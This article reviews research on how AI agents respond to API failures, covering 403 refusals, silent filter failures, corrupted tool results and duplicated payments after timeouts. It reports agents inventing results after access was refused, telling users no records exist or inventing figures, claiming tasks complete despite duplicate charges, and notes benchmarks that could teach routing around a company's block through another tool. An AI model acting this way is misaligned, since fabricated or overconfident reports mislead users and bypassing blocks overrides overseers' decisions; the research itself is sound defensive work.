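Unlike a 503 response, a 403 often means that the service is working as its operator intends, because someone limited what the token may do and the server enforced the limit. Even if the limit is a mistake, the agent has no authority to remove it. The agent should tell the user which operation the server refused and leave the decision to someone who can grant access. It shouldn't search for another credential, because that would take the decision away from that person.

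Woo and colleagues tested this with Qwen Code, a coding agent, on six small tasks. Each task needed data from a service that always returned a 403 error and a message saying that a token was required. Without their software, which tells the model that the error is unrecoverable, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. It sent an average of 7.7 and 3.8 requests respectively, and in 33% and 50% of runs it wrote a results file anyway, whose contents it must have invented. With the software, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs, sent one request each time and invented nothing. The sample is small, but it shows that an agent that treats a refusal as a fault may invent results as well as waste requests.

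Benchmarks can reward the wrong response to a refusal. In one of Xu and Wu's tests, a service refused one operation until the agent logged in again. Agents that received only the cause of the refusal nearly always stopped, which is the normal response to a 403, and scored zero. Logging in again would have been acceptable because the agents already had the service's credentials from earlier in the conversation, but they could not tell from the message that it would restore the missing permission.

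ToolMaze counts "Access Forbidden" and "Account Suspended" as permanent errors. At its three higher levels, an agent can pass by switching to another tool that does the same job. This is sensible if a weather service has closed the account and another service is available. But if a company has blocked an agent from sending payments through one tool, making the same payment through another would bypass the block, and an agent trained on such scores could learn to do this.

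## Failed calls that look successful

In a silent failure, a service misinterprets a request or ignores part of it but still reports success. The agent then gets a well-formed response that doesn't match its request, and no error to show that the call failed.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent four calls to a commercial people-search service. All four filtered for vice presidents, and three also filtered by company size (51 to 200 employees). Otherwise, the calls differed only in how they expressed these filters.

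| Seniority | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

All four calls returned status 200 and no error message. The service uses the term `vp`, so a search for `vice_president` returned nobody, and an agent could conclude that no such people exist. The size range also needs a comma, so the service ignored `51-200` and returned vice presidents at companies of every size. The ignored filter is more dangerous than the empty result because an agent might question zero matches but has little reason to question 160,884 plausible records.

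### Kinds of silent failure

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent empty | The service doesn't recognise a value and returns nothing | `vice_president` returns 0 records |
| Silent drop | The service ignores a filter and returns too much | `51-200` has no effect |
| Silent coercion | The service reads a value as a different one | A service might read `51-200` as 51 |
| Semantic downgrade | The agent weakens the request to fit the terms it has seen | The user wants certified pre-owned cars and the agent searches for used ones |

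In a semantic downgrade, the service answers the call correctly, so only someone who knows what the user wanted can spot the mistake. A program can detect the other three by comparing calls. Li and colleagues tested each parameter as follows:

1. Send a search without the parameter, twice, to see how much the results vary on their own.
2. Send the same search with a valid value.
3. Send it again with an altered value, such as a synonym, a different separator or a misspelling.

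The program compares the number of results and the first five records. If the altered value gives the same results as the valid one, the service handled it correctly. The failure is a silent empty if the altered value returns nothing while the valid value returns records, and a silent drop if the results are the same as when the parameter is left out. Any other result counts as silent coercion. The researchers excluded parameters for which even a valid value changed nothing. This may have hidden some failures, because a service that always ignores a parameter produces the same pattern.

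### Constraints that a program can check

The people-search service's schema defines seniority only as a string, so `vice_president` passes a schema check. Such loose definitions are common. Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public OpenAPI specifications, and only 15.2% of the parameters had a constraint that a program could check beyond the basic type, such as a list of allowed values or a numeric limit. In 40.1% of the specifications, at least one constraint appeared only in prose.

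Some of the other 84.8% of parameters are fine without a list of allowed values, such as a field for a person's name. The problem with `vice_president` is that the documentation gives its allowed values only in prose. This problem affected just 0.3% of the public parameters that the audit could identify.

The researchers then ran the three-call comparison on live services from 27 vendors, with 219 altered values for 71 parameters. They excluded cases where the service correctly understood the altered value. Of the remaining calls, 44 of the 61 that broke a prose-only constraint failed silently, while none of the 111 that broke a checkable constraint did.

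The experiment's design partly explains this contrast. All calls went through Monid, a commercial gateway that checks requests against the published schema before forwarding them. Monid rejected 110 of the 111 calls, so the vendors never received them. The result shows that enforcing a schema stops bad values, but it doesn't show that vendors with detailed schemas handle bad values better. Monid's checks also missed some errors. When the researchers sent five endpoints a parameter that the schema didn't define, one rejected it and four ignored it.

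A test without a gateway suggests that publishing a schema isn't enough to prevent silent failures. For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests directly to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned the unfiltered total. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Three APIs ignored a filter when its value contained a typo, and six of the 14 that the researchers could test returned shorter pages than requested without an error. Eleven of the 15 failed silently in at least one way. At least nine of the ten that ignored a wrong filter name publish a list of their parameters, but their servers don't enforce it.

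### What agents told users

Li and colleagues also gave twelve models search tasks in ordinary English. They limited the tool to three parameters because some models otherwise filled in fields whose values they couldn't know. With all twenty parameters available, two models invented such a value in every call.

The description of the `department` parameter gave one example, `executive`, although the service accepts at least 18 terms. The models had to find engineers, customer service staff and other groups whose obvious names the service doesn't accept. All 88 attempts that the researchers could score returned nothing. When a parameter's description listed every accepted term, only 9 of 178 attempts failed. For example, when asked for people with "verified" email addresses, the models sent the correct term, `valid`, in all 23 attempts.

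The 88 failures out of 88 show that none of the models could guess the vocabulary from one example. They don't show how often models would fail on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose tasks that would expose the missing terms.

In a further test, the models saw the service's response and could call it again before answering. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The agent tried a different value in 11 of these (12%) but never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, often without any qualification, and in 12% it invented a figure. When the service returned nothing for a question about how many people work in engineering at US companies, one model answered that there were none and another answered 5 to 7 million.

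The study's 12% detection rate counts only agents that tried another value. Most answers included some caution, and one from an Anthropic model noted that the department filter might need a different value. That is also a sign of detection, though it leaves the user to solve a problem the agent was better placed to investigate.

The retries failed because the models tried synonyms. One searched for security staff under `information security`, `security` and `cybersecurity`, but the service lists them under `it`. Another model removed the filter and received 42,619,384 records. Removing a filter can help check whether an empty result is plausible, but an agent that reported the larger result as the answer would have silently dropped the filter itself.

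### A one-line fix

The service could prevent these empty results by listing its accepted terms in the schema. The last line below is the addition, shortened here:

```yaml
department:
  description: Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'.
  type: string
  enum: [executive, hr, it, legal, marketing, sales]
```

With the full list, failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The list gives the model the valid terms and lets a validator reject anything else. Across all trials with such lists, only 3 of 395 calls used an unlisted value.

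However, the list doesn't guarantee the right records. Li and colleagues recovered no term for engineers, so a model has to choose something close, such as `it`. The three-call comparison can't show whether those are the records the user wanted.

The fix made no difference where the models already knew the vocabulary. On two other services, none of the 355 calls silently returned an empty result. One service had a language filter with no documented values, but every model used standard codes such as `en` and `fr`. The other was a car search that described condition as "used or new" but also accepted `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When the user wanted certified pre-owned cars, the models didn't invent a term but searched for `used` in all 23 attempts, which returned plausible but wrong results. A complete list of values in the schema eliminated these errors as well.

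The live tests covered only cheap, read-only endpoints available through Monid, and the agent trials used three services, so the percentages don't describe APIs in general. The authors are affiliated with the organisation that runs Monid. They argue that the results make its vendors look bad rather than making the gateway look good, but a finding that validation prevents silent failures favours a company whose gateway validates requests. They released the transcripts and an identifier for every call, so other researchers can check the results.

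The read-only sample also leaves out the most harmful case, a bulk deletion in which the service ignores the filter. Such a call could delete far more records than the filter specified.

### Information lost on the way to the agent

Some silent failures arise in the wrapper, the code that turns an API into a tool for agents. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific databases in ToolUniverse, a collection of research tools for agents. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. The API caused 52 of the failures and the wrapper caused 25. Most of the others came from the database itself or from the agent misinterpreting the result.

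For example, a search of EMDB, a database of over 61,000 biological structures, returns at most 1,000 records, which an agent may mistake for the complete set of matches. The API of the microbial database BV-BRC returns quality scores for each genome, but the wrapper around it leaves them out. Because the scores never reach the agent, even a better model couldn't distinguish a reliable genome from a contaminated one.

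The audit doesn't measure how common silent failures are, because the researchers built their test cases around suspected faults. They also defined silent failures broadly, including features available on a database's website but missing from its API.

### Plausible but wrong values

A service can also apply every filter correctly and still return a wrong value, for instance from an outdated cache. In each of 374 trials, Kraishan corrupted one tool result without changing its format, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or removing an item from a list. The agents treated the result as a problem in 58.8% of these trials, compared with 91.3% after an explicit error. Some of these responses probably weren't real detections, since the agents also reported problems in about a quarter of trials without an injected fault.

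Agents had some chance of noticing these faults because the corrupted value could contradict other information, as when a fuel level exceeds the tank's capacity. The ignored company-size filter creates no such contradiction.

Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families and found that more reasoning didn't help. Across all the faults, the reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often, though they changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered about equally well. Telling the models to check every result also made little difference. Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 60.6% of corrupted values without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

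Corruption hardly affected the final state of the test environment. The final state matched that of a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials, about as often as two fault-free runs matched each other. But this comparison doesn't include what the agent tells the user, which is how a wrong value that the agent only reads does most of its harm. Kraishan used a language model to judge from the agent's text whether the agent had noticed the fault, and the model's judgments agreed with a human's on 86% of a sample.

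Agents may accept a wrong result when they could have answered correctly themselves. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), models that scored 85 to 94% without a tool accepted the tool's corrupted results on 49 to 60% of the questions they had answered correctly on their own. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading results can make an agent perform worse than one that gets no tool feedback.

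When a tool returns no usable value, an instruction more specific than "check every result" may help. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that gave them a way to report a failure cut that rate to about a tenth. But an agent can report a failure only if it suspects one, so some researchers have moved the checking into the host.

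### Outcome Monitors

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, use a program that learns what a tool's normal results look like and warns the agent about unusual ones. It works as follows:

1. The program examines results from fault-free runs and looks for patterns. For example, a price may always be positive, or a response may always repeat the flight number from the request.
2. It keeps a pattern as a rule only if the pattern held in every example and there were enough examples.
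3. During a task, it compares each new result with the rules for that tool. A result that passes goes to the agent unchanged.
4. If a result breaks a rule, the program adds a warning that names the rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover. The agent still sees the result and may ignore the warning.

None of these steps needs an extra call to a language model. Four DeepSeek and Qwen models each attempted 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, all with silent faults. The monitor raised the number of completed runs from 35 of 320 (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%).

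The list of alternative tools seems to have produced most of this gain. In a separate test, agents given a warning without the list did about as well as agents given no warning, and adding the list raised completion by 11.4 points. Naming the broken rule made no measurable difference compared with a general caution, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

In an audit on ToolMaze, the monitor flagged 79.6% of faulty results and 1.39% of normal ones. False alarms can still change what an agent does. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, agents completed 74 tasks with the monitor and 74 without it, but five of the tasks succeeded only with the monitor and another five only without it.

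The monitor did worse on faults that were modelled on real incidents and written by an author who hadn't seen its rules. It detected about 46% of them. Task completion didn't improve, partly because the agents already finished about two thirds of these tasks without it. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that its rules could express, such as a wrong type, but only 6 of 27 faults inside plausible text.

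This method also has trouble detecting an ignored filter, because a wrong count of 160,884 is a positive whole number, like the correct one. When Dip and colleagues tested Outcome Monitors on wrong counts, the rules flagged only 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one. Agents gave a wrong answer in 72.2% of the faulty runs, compared with 74.0% without any protection.

### Invariant checks in the host

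Dip and colleagues instead have the host send extra queries whose answers must agree if the service works. Such a required relationship is called an invariant. For two filters $A$ and $B$, the number of records that match must satisfy

$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

Suppose a catalogue has 120 tumour samples, 90 of which passed quality control, and the server ignores the quality filter.

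1. The agent asks how many tumour samples passed, and the server returns 120.
2. The host asks how many tumour samples did not pass. The server ignores the filter again and returns 120.
3. The host asks for the number of tumour samples without a quality filter, and the server returns 120.
4. Because 120 + 120 is not 120, the host knows that at least one count is wrong. It repeats the agent's call and the check once.
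5. If the check fails again, the host removes the count from the response and tells the agent that it could not verify the number.
6. If the agent reports an unverified count anyway, the host rejects the answer up to twice, then reports that the count cannot be determined.

With more than two filters, the host runs the test for each one. Two other checks cover simpler cases. A parameter check rejects any request with a parameter name that isn't in the published specification. A value swap changes a filter's value, for instance from one species to another, and an unchanged count suggests that the server ignored the filter.

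The researchers tested the method with seven open models on 36 counting tasks and six kinds of fault in a simulated catalogue. The table compares ways of acting on a failed invariant check.

| What the host does | Wrong answers when there is a fault | Correct answers when there is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warns it and allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
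| Withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A warning alone helped little, because the agents usually reported the suspect count anyway. Letting them give no answer helped much more, but the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the count kept that rate below 4% for every model.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, gave wrong answers in 89.4% of the faulty runs without protection and in none when the host withheld the count. It also followed warnings better than the open models, giving wrong answers in only 11.3% of faulty runs. But the warnings reduced its correct answers on fault-free tasks from 98.6% to 77.8%, while withholding the count didn't reduce them. The GPT-5.6 runs in the simulated catalogue took place inside the biotechnology company Genentech, which does not allow the researchers to release the logs.

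Withholding counts prevents wrong answers mostly by giving the user no answer. When a fault was present, withholding reduced the share of correct answers from the open models from 16.4% to 2.4%, and the user got no count in 95.8% of runs. Dip and colleagues later tested the host alone, without a model, on six new kinds of fault. Wrong counts fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but the host also withheld 43 of the 84 counts that were correct despite the fault.

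False alarms were rare on healthy services, and the invariant held in all 25 queries tested on live APIs. It can fail on a working service if some records have missing values, because a sample with no recorded quality result may count as neither passed nor not passed. It can also fail if someone adds a record between the queries. The extra queries also take time, and faulty runs averaged 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2.

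In tests on nine real research APIs, the researchers gave the open models documentation with one wrong filter name, and 89.8% of the models' answers were wrong. With every check active, wrong answers fell to 21.3% and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. The simple parameter check alone did just as well, because it rejected the wrong name and returned the permitted names, so the agent could often correct its call.

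The parameter check can't help if a parameter's name is right but its value is badly formatted. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, every answer was wrong with the parameter check alone. Adding the other checks reduced wrong answers to 20%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct, and most of the rest gave no count.

The results were closer in a direct comparison with Outcome Monitors on ToolMaze. ToolMaze tasks allow no exact invariants, so Dip and colleagues' host could only repeat a suspicious call and then warn the agent. With this host, agents completed 36.0% of tasks with silent faults, compared with 30.5% for Outcome Monitors, but 4.6 points fewer when there was no fault. Sending every call twice did better than either method, at 43.7%, because half of the faults disappeared on the second call, but it also repeated bookings,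 payments and messages.

The invariant checks would not catch the people-search service's empty result. If a service returns nobody for `vice_president`, it should return everyone for "not `vice_president`", and the two counts add up to the correct total. The value-swap check would also pass, because changing the value to `vp` changes the count. Dip and colleagues classify an empty result for a misspelt value as correct behaviour, since the service applied the filter. The host needs the list of terms the service accepts to catch this mistake.

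## Timeouts and duplicated actions

Most explicit errors tell the agent that its call had no effect. A timeout doesn't. Suppose an agent has to charge a customer $49 for an invoice. It sends this request, but no reply arrives within the time limit:

```http
POST /charges HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Authorization: Bearer [access token]
Content-Type: application/json

{"customer": "17", "invoice": "1042", "amount_cents": 4900}
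```

At least five things may have happened:

- The service never carried out the request, so the customer has paid nothing.
- The service charged the customer, but the reply got lost.
- The request is still in progress, perhaps in a queue, and the charge will go through later.
- The service did part of the work, such as taking the money without marking the invoice as paid.
- The network delivered the request twice, and the service charged the customer twice.

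The agent can see the same timeout in all five cases. After a double delivery, it may see an ordinary success instead, because one of the two replies can still arrive. A timeout is an ambiguous outcome because the caller can't tell whether the action took effect. A 500 error can be just as ambiguous, since a server may fail after making the charge. Resending the request may charge the customer twice, while not resending it may leave the company unpaid.

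A repeated request matters less if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft IETF standard, lists GET, PUT and DELETE as idempotent and POST and PATCH as not. Sending the tic-tac-toe request twice still leaves one X on the board, because it uses PUT to set a square, but sending the charge request twice creates two charges.

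### Why checking first is not enough

After a timeout, the agent can check the customer's list of charges and resend the request only if the charge is missing. This works if the service never carried out the request or if only the reply got lost. But if the request is still in progress, the list doesn't show the charge yet, so the agent sends a second request and both go through.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that waiting longer before checking helps only if the agent knows how long a request can stay in progress. Let $T$ be the longest the agent takes to finish the task when the original request was lost. Let $\lambda$ be the time a new charge takes to appear in the list, and $\delta$ the time from the timeout until a delayed charge goes through.

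1. Suppose the service never carried out the original request. The task can then succeed only if the agent sends the charge again, so an agent that always finishes must do so within time $T$.
2. Now suppose the original is still in progress, with $\delta > T + \lambda$. Up to time $T$, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen in step 1, a timeout and a list without the charge.
3. The agent can act only on what it sees, so it sends the charge again here too.
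4. The original then goes through as well, and the customer pays twice.

However long the agent waits before resending a request, the original could be delayed even longer and then cause a double charge. The agent could avoid every double charge by never resending, but then it would fail to collect the payment whenever the original was lost. If the agent knows that no request can stay in progress for longer than $\Delta$, it can wait for $\Delta + \lambda$, check the list and safely resend the charge if it is missing. Few APIs document such a limit.

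The proof assumes that the agent sees only the service's responses and records. Someone with access to the service's internal queue could tell the two situations apart, so asking a person can help even when the agent's own checks can't settle the question.

### Why an idempotency key is enough

An idempotency key is a label that the client attaches to a request so that the service carries it out at most once. In the format that Jena and colleagues propose, the agent would add one header to the charge:

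```http
Idempotency-Key: "charge-invoice-1042"
```

*Idempotent requests* describes how the payment company Stripe handles such a key. Stripe saves the status code and body of the first response. If another request arrives with the same key, it returns the saved response instead of making a second charge. If the key is the same but the amount or customer has changed, it returns an error.

The agent can now repeat the request with the same key until the service confirms the charge. Li proves that this produces exactly one charge, because the agent keeps trying until one goes through and the shared key prevents any other copy, including one in a queue or one that the network duplicated, from creating a second. If the work was partly completed, the service must also resume where it stopped.

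The table compares the two methods for the $49 charge.

| What happened | Check, then resend if missing | Resend with the same key |
|---|---|---|
| Never carried out | One charge | One charge |
| Carried out, reply lost | One charge | One charge |
| Still in progress | Two charges | One charge |
| Partly done | One, if the agent repeats only the missing part | One, if the service resumes |
| Delivered twice | Two charges | One charge |

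The agent must include the idempotency key in its first request. If it adds the key only when it retries, the service can't match the retry to the original request and may carry out both.

### How agents behave after a timeout

Li's LIMBO benchmark tests agents in these situations. It simulates six services, for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its twelve kinds of task include charging two or three customers for an invoice and then emailing the finance team. The software causes a fault in one chosen write and records everything the services actually did. A duplicate counts even if the agent later reverses it, because a refunded customer was still charged twice.

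Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, varying the host, the services' rules and the recovery method. Eight of the twelve faults leave the agent uncertain or misinformed about the outcome, and the other four are explicit errors such as a rate limit. Agents can usually read back what they wrote. They can also wait on a simulated clock, ask a simulated operator who knows what happened, or finish with a list of operations they are unsure about.

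The table shows how often the agents caused a duplicate in the main experiment, which used a minimal host. The first column combines lost replies, 500 errors after a completed action, and partly completed batches.

| Model | Checking could settle it | Still in progress | Delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
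| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

Li classes the first six as frontier models. When the only problem was a lost reply, they caused duplicates in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before trying again. The rate was 8% after a 500 error that hid a completed action, 56% when the request was still in progress, and 74% after a double delivery. GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash caused duplicates in 18% of episodes with a lost reply and 47% with a misleading 500 error.

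These percentages come from episodes in which Li deliberately caused the fault. How often a deployed agent duplicates an action also depends on how often real requests time out while still in progress, which LIMBO doesn't measure.

In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn, and its first attempt timed out. The agent listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and published it again. It then opened a ticket, sent an email and reported the task as complete. The first post appeared 90 simulated seconds after the agent sent it, so the announcement was published twice. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault but asked the operator instead of publishing again, and the announcement appeared once.

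All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request created a duplicate. Nearly all were using records that update late, such as an email folder that can take two minutes to show a sent message. They waited two minutes from the timeout, but the message might not appear until two minutes after the delayed request went through. Of the 84 episodes in which the agent never repeated the write, all but one ended with exactly one copy.

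When a request was delivered twice, the service reported success, so the agents had no error to react to and the models' duplication rates were almost identical. In the episodes without a duplicate, probably either the write was idempotent or the agent had sent an idempotency key in advance.

Li estimated how much each factor contributed to the explained variation in duplicates. When checking could show whether the original request had succeeded, the choice of model accounted for 53%. When it couldn't, the model accounted for only 8%, and the service's rules, including whether it accepts keys and whether its records are up to date, accounted for 81%.

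### Misplaced confidence

The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate. In 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

Agents sometimes duplicated fewer actions when they couldn't check whether the first attempt had worked. One simulated social platform had no way to list posts, and agents duplicated only 13% of writes there when a fault hid a completed or delayed action. For other non-idempotent writes without keys, the rate was 28% if the records updated immediately and 31% if they updated late. Frontier agents usually asked the operator when they had no list to consult, but trusted an empty result when they had one. This comparison depends on a single platform and on an operator who always knew the truth, so it is a weak argument for removing the ability to check.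 It does suggest that a service should indicate when its records may be out of date. When Li removed that information from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in a smaller test.

Every task in LIMBO also asked for each action to happen exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% when the agent could check whether the action had happened, and from 58% to 71% when the request was still in progress. Most of the first increase came from the weaker models, while the frontier models went from 4% to 7%. People who ask an agent to charge a customer rarely add "exactly once", so LIMBO's main results may understate how often agents duplicate actions in practice.

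The choice of host made little difference to the duplicate rate. GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and a third host called Hermes had rates of 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for the minimal host running the same models. Li restricted all of them to LIMBO's tools and gave them the same instructions, which would hide some differences between them.

Many software libraries automatically repeat a request after a timeout without notifying the model. In a test with four models, every action was done exactly once in 72% of episodes without this feature and in 50% with it. The model can't prevent these duplicates, because the library sends the second request before the model receives any error.

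### Keys on every write, or waiting

In LIMBO's normal version, only billing and one social platform accept idempotency keys. Li created a second version in which every non-idempotent write accepts a key, and described the new parameter in the tool definitions. Four models used a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for requests still in progress and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries.

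The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Agents retried a delayed request with its original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two more, the agent changed the key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the end, and both created duplicates. For the $49 charge, the service would treat a request with the key `charge-invoice-1042-retry1` as a new payment.

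A host can prevent these mistakes by attaching the key itself and reusing it for every attempt. Li tested a small program that attached missing keys, checked before retries and blocked repeats it couldn't verify. When keys were available on every write, the program raised exactly-once success to 99%. It didn't replace keys that the model had changed, and Li suggests adding this.

Li also tested waiting for a fixed period before checking. In one set of episodes, every delayed request went through after 90 seconds. In another, the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours. The table shows how often each method carried out every action exactly once, and how long an episode took on the simulated clock.

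| Method | 90-second delay | Time | Varying delay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | 3.8 min | – | – |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | – | – | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 0.9 min | 92% | 0.9 min |
| Keys, with the host's program | 93% | 1.5 min | 94% | 1.5 min |

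When every delay was 90 seconds, waiting two minutes worked better than keys because it didn't rely on the agents to use keys properly. But it worked only because the wait was longer than the delay, and a developer would have to know the longest possible delay in advance. When delays varied, even a one-hour wait covered only 82% of them. The exact success rates depend on the range of delays Li chose, but any fixed wait would miss some requests if the service had no upper limit on delays.

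Li added the tests of keys and waiting after registering the study's original plan, so they are exploratory. They are still good evidence that keys work when the service enforces them, as it always did in the simulator, because the improvement was large and none of the 432 retries with the original key created a duplicate.

### Choosing the right key

An agent may see several keys in its logs and have to pick the one that belongs to the operation it is retrying. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how the description of a second key affects this choice. The model had to recover from a timeout while creating an issue, publishing a release, posting a review comment or starting an automated build. The prompt gave the original key and explained the service's rules in detail. A lookup had found no result, but the prompt warned that the lookup could be out of date and that the original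 request might still go through.

The model had to make one choice: retry with or without a key, wait, stop and report completion, or leave the matter unresolved. Repeating the request with its original key was always safe and would complete the task. In most conditions, the prompt also contained a second key that offered no protection. The table shows what GPT-5.6 Luna did in 40 decisions for each description of that key.

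| Description of the second key | Used the original key | Used the second key | Left it unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The phrase "recovery key" probably made the second key sound like the one to use, although the prompt stated that different keys don't protect each other. The pattern held for new wordings, with Luna using the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the descriptions contained "recovery key" and in 113 of 120 when they were neutral. In the first test, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the original key in all 40 decisions for every description.

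A count of duplicates would miss part of this effect. Neither "Alternative" nor "Unrelated" led to duplicates, but "Unrelated" made Luna much more likely to leave the task unfinished. A final-state score would count a retry with the wrong key as successful if the original request had failed for good, but the same retry would create a duplicate if the original was still in progress or had succeeded without appearing in the lookup. Liu and colleagues calculated the result of each decision in all three situations, and they therefore judge a retry by what the model could know. They consider it justified if the original key protects it, or if reliable evidence shows that the original request had no effect and can't have one later.

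In another test, the models had no key and only "weak" evidence that the original had failed. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 were 17 to 27 percentage points less likely to retry when retrying was the first option listed. None of these retries had adequate protection, but the prompt didn't explain what weak evidence meant, so the result mainly shows that the order of options can affect the decision.

All of these models ran with reasoning turned off, on four artificial tasks. Single decisions can also poorly predict how a model behaves in longer tasks. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol one decision without a key, it left the matter unresolved in all 128 trials. In LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, the same model duplicated 65% of requests still in progress. The tasks and settings differed, but a model that declines to retry when asked directly may still retry later in a task.

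### A wrapper that checks before retrying

A developer can also move the check out of the model and into the code that runs the tools. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper that works roughly as follows for a charge:

1. The wrapper sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the outcome is ambiguous, it waits and then looks for the charge, including the right customer and amount.
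3. If it finds the charge, it reports success to the agent.
4. If it establishes that the charge is missing, it sends the request again with the same key, at most once.
5. If it can't establish either, it doesn't send the request again.

They tested the wrapper with a small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They ran 300 episodes at three fault levels. At the highest level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%.

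The comparison favours the wrapper because the unprotected agent was instructed to retry immediately, without checking or using keys. The result shows that checking is better than retrying blindly, but not how much the wrapper would help an agent that already checks.

Li's tests suggest that the wrapper would help such an agent very little. With a similar wrapper, the share of episodes with exactly-once success stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, and rose only from 59% to 62% even for the weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The wrapper can't detect a request that is still in progress any better than the model can.

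Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also tried a version of the wrapper that checks but never retries. On the customer task, it succeeded in about 80% of runs and caused duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for the full wrapper. They treat the two versions as comparable, so most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding unnecessary retries. However, a version that never retries can't collect a payment if the request was lost.

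Their method generates each key from the action, its details and a period of time, so two deliberate, identical charges in the same period could get the same key, and the service would make only one. If the agent retried a charge in the next period, the key would change and no longer prevent a duplicate. Basing the key on an invoice number or another identifier for the intended payment avoids both problems.

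A protective layer can make an agent less careful. In the normal version of LIMBO, where most writes accept no key, Li's host program told GPT-6 Sol that the program would verify the outcome before any retry. With this message, the model asked the operator in 3% of episodes with a delayed request, down from 12%. Duplicates in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%, because the program's check couldn't detect the delayed request. The host should tell the model that the outcome is unknown without promising to resolve it.

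### Timeouts in MCP

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency warned that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that developers often overlook it. MCP servers can label a tool as idempotent, but the label is only a hint.

The protocol's July release, which followed the NSA's May guidance, made the question more pressing. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a broken response stream now loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new ID. If a billing tool had already charged the customer when the stream broke, the second request could charge the customer again. The server can't use the request ID to recognize the duplicate because the ID changes on every attempt. A tool that makes payments therefore needs an idempotency key among its arguments, and the agent or host has to send the same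 key on every attempt.

Disconnecting doesn't reliably stop the first attempt either. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires the server to treat a closed stream as a cancellation, but only recommends that it stop work "as soon as practical". The charge may already have gone through by then.

For longer jobs, an optional extension lets the server return a task handle, which the client can use to check progress instead of guessing. If the connection fails before the handle arrives, the client cannot check the task's progress or find it by listing existing tasks, because the July release removed the list operation.

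### Keys on real services

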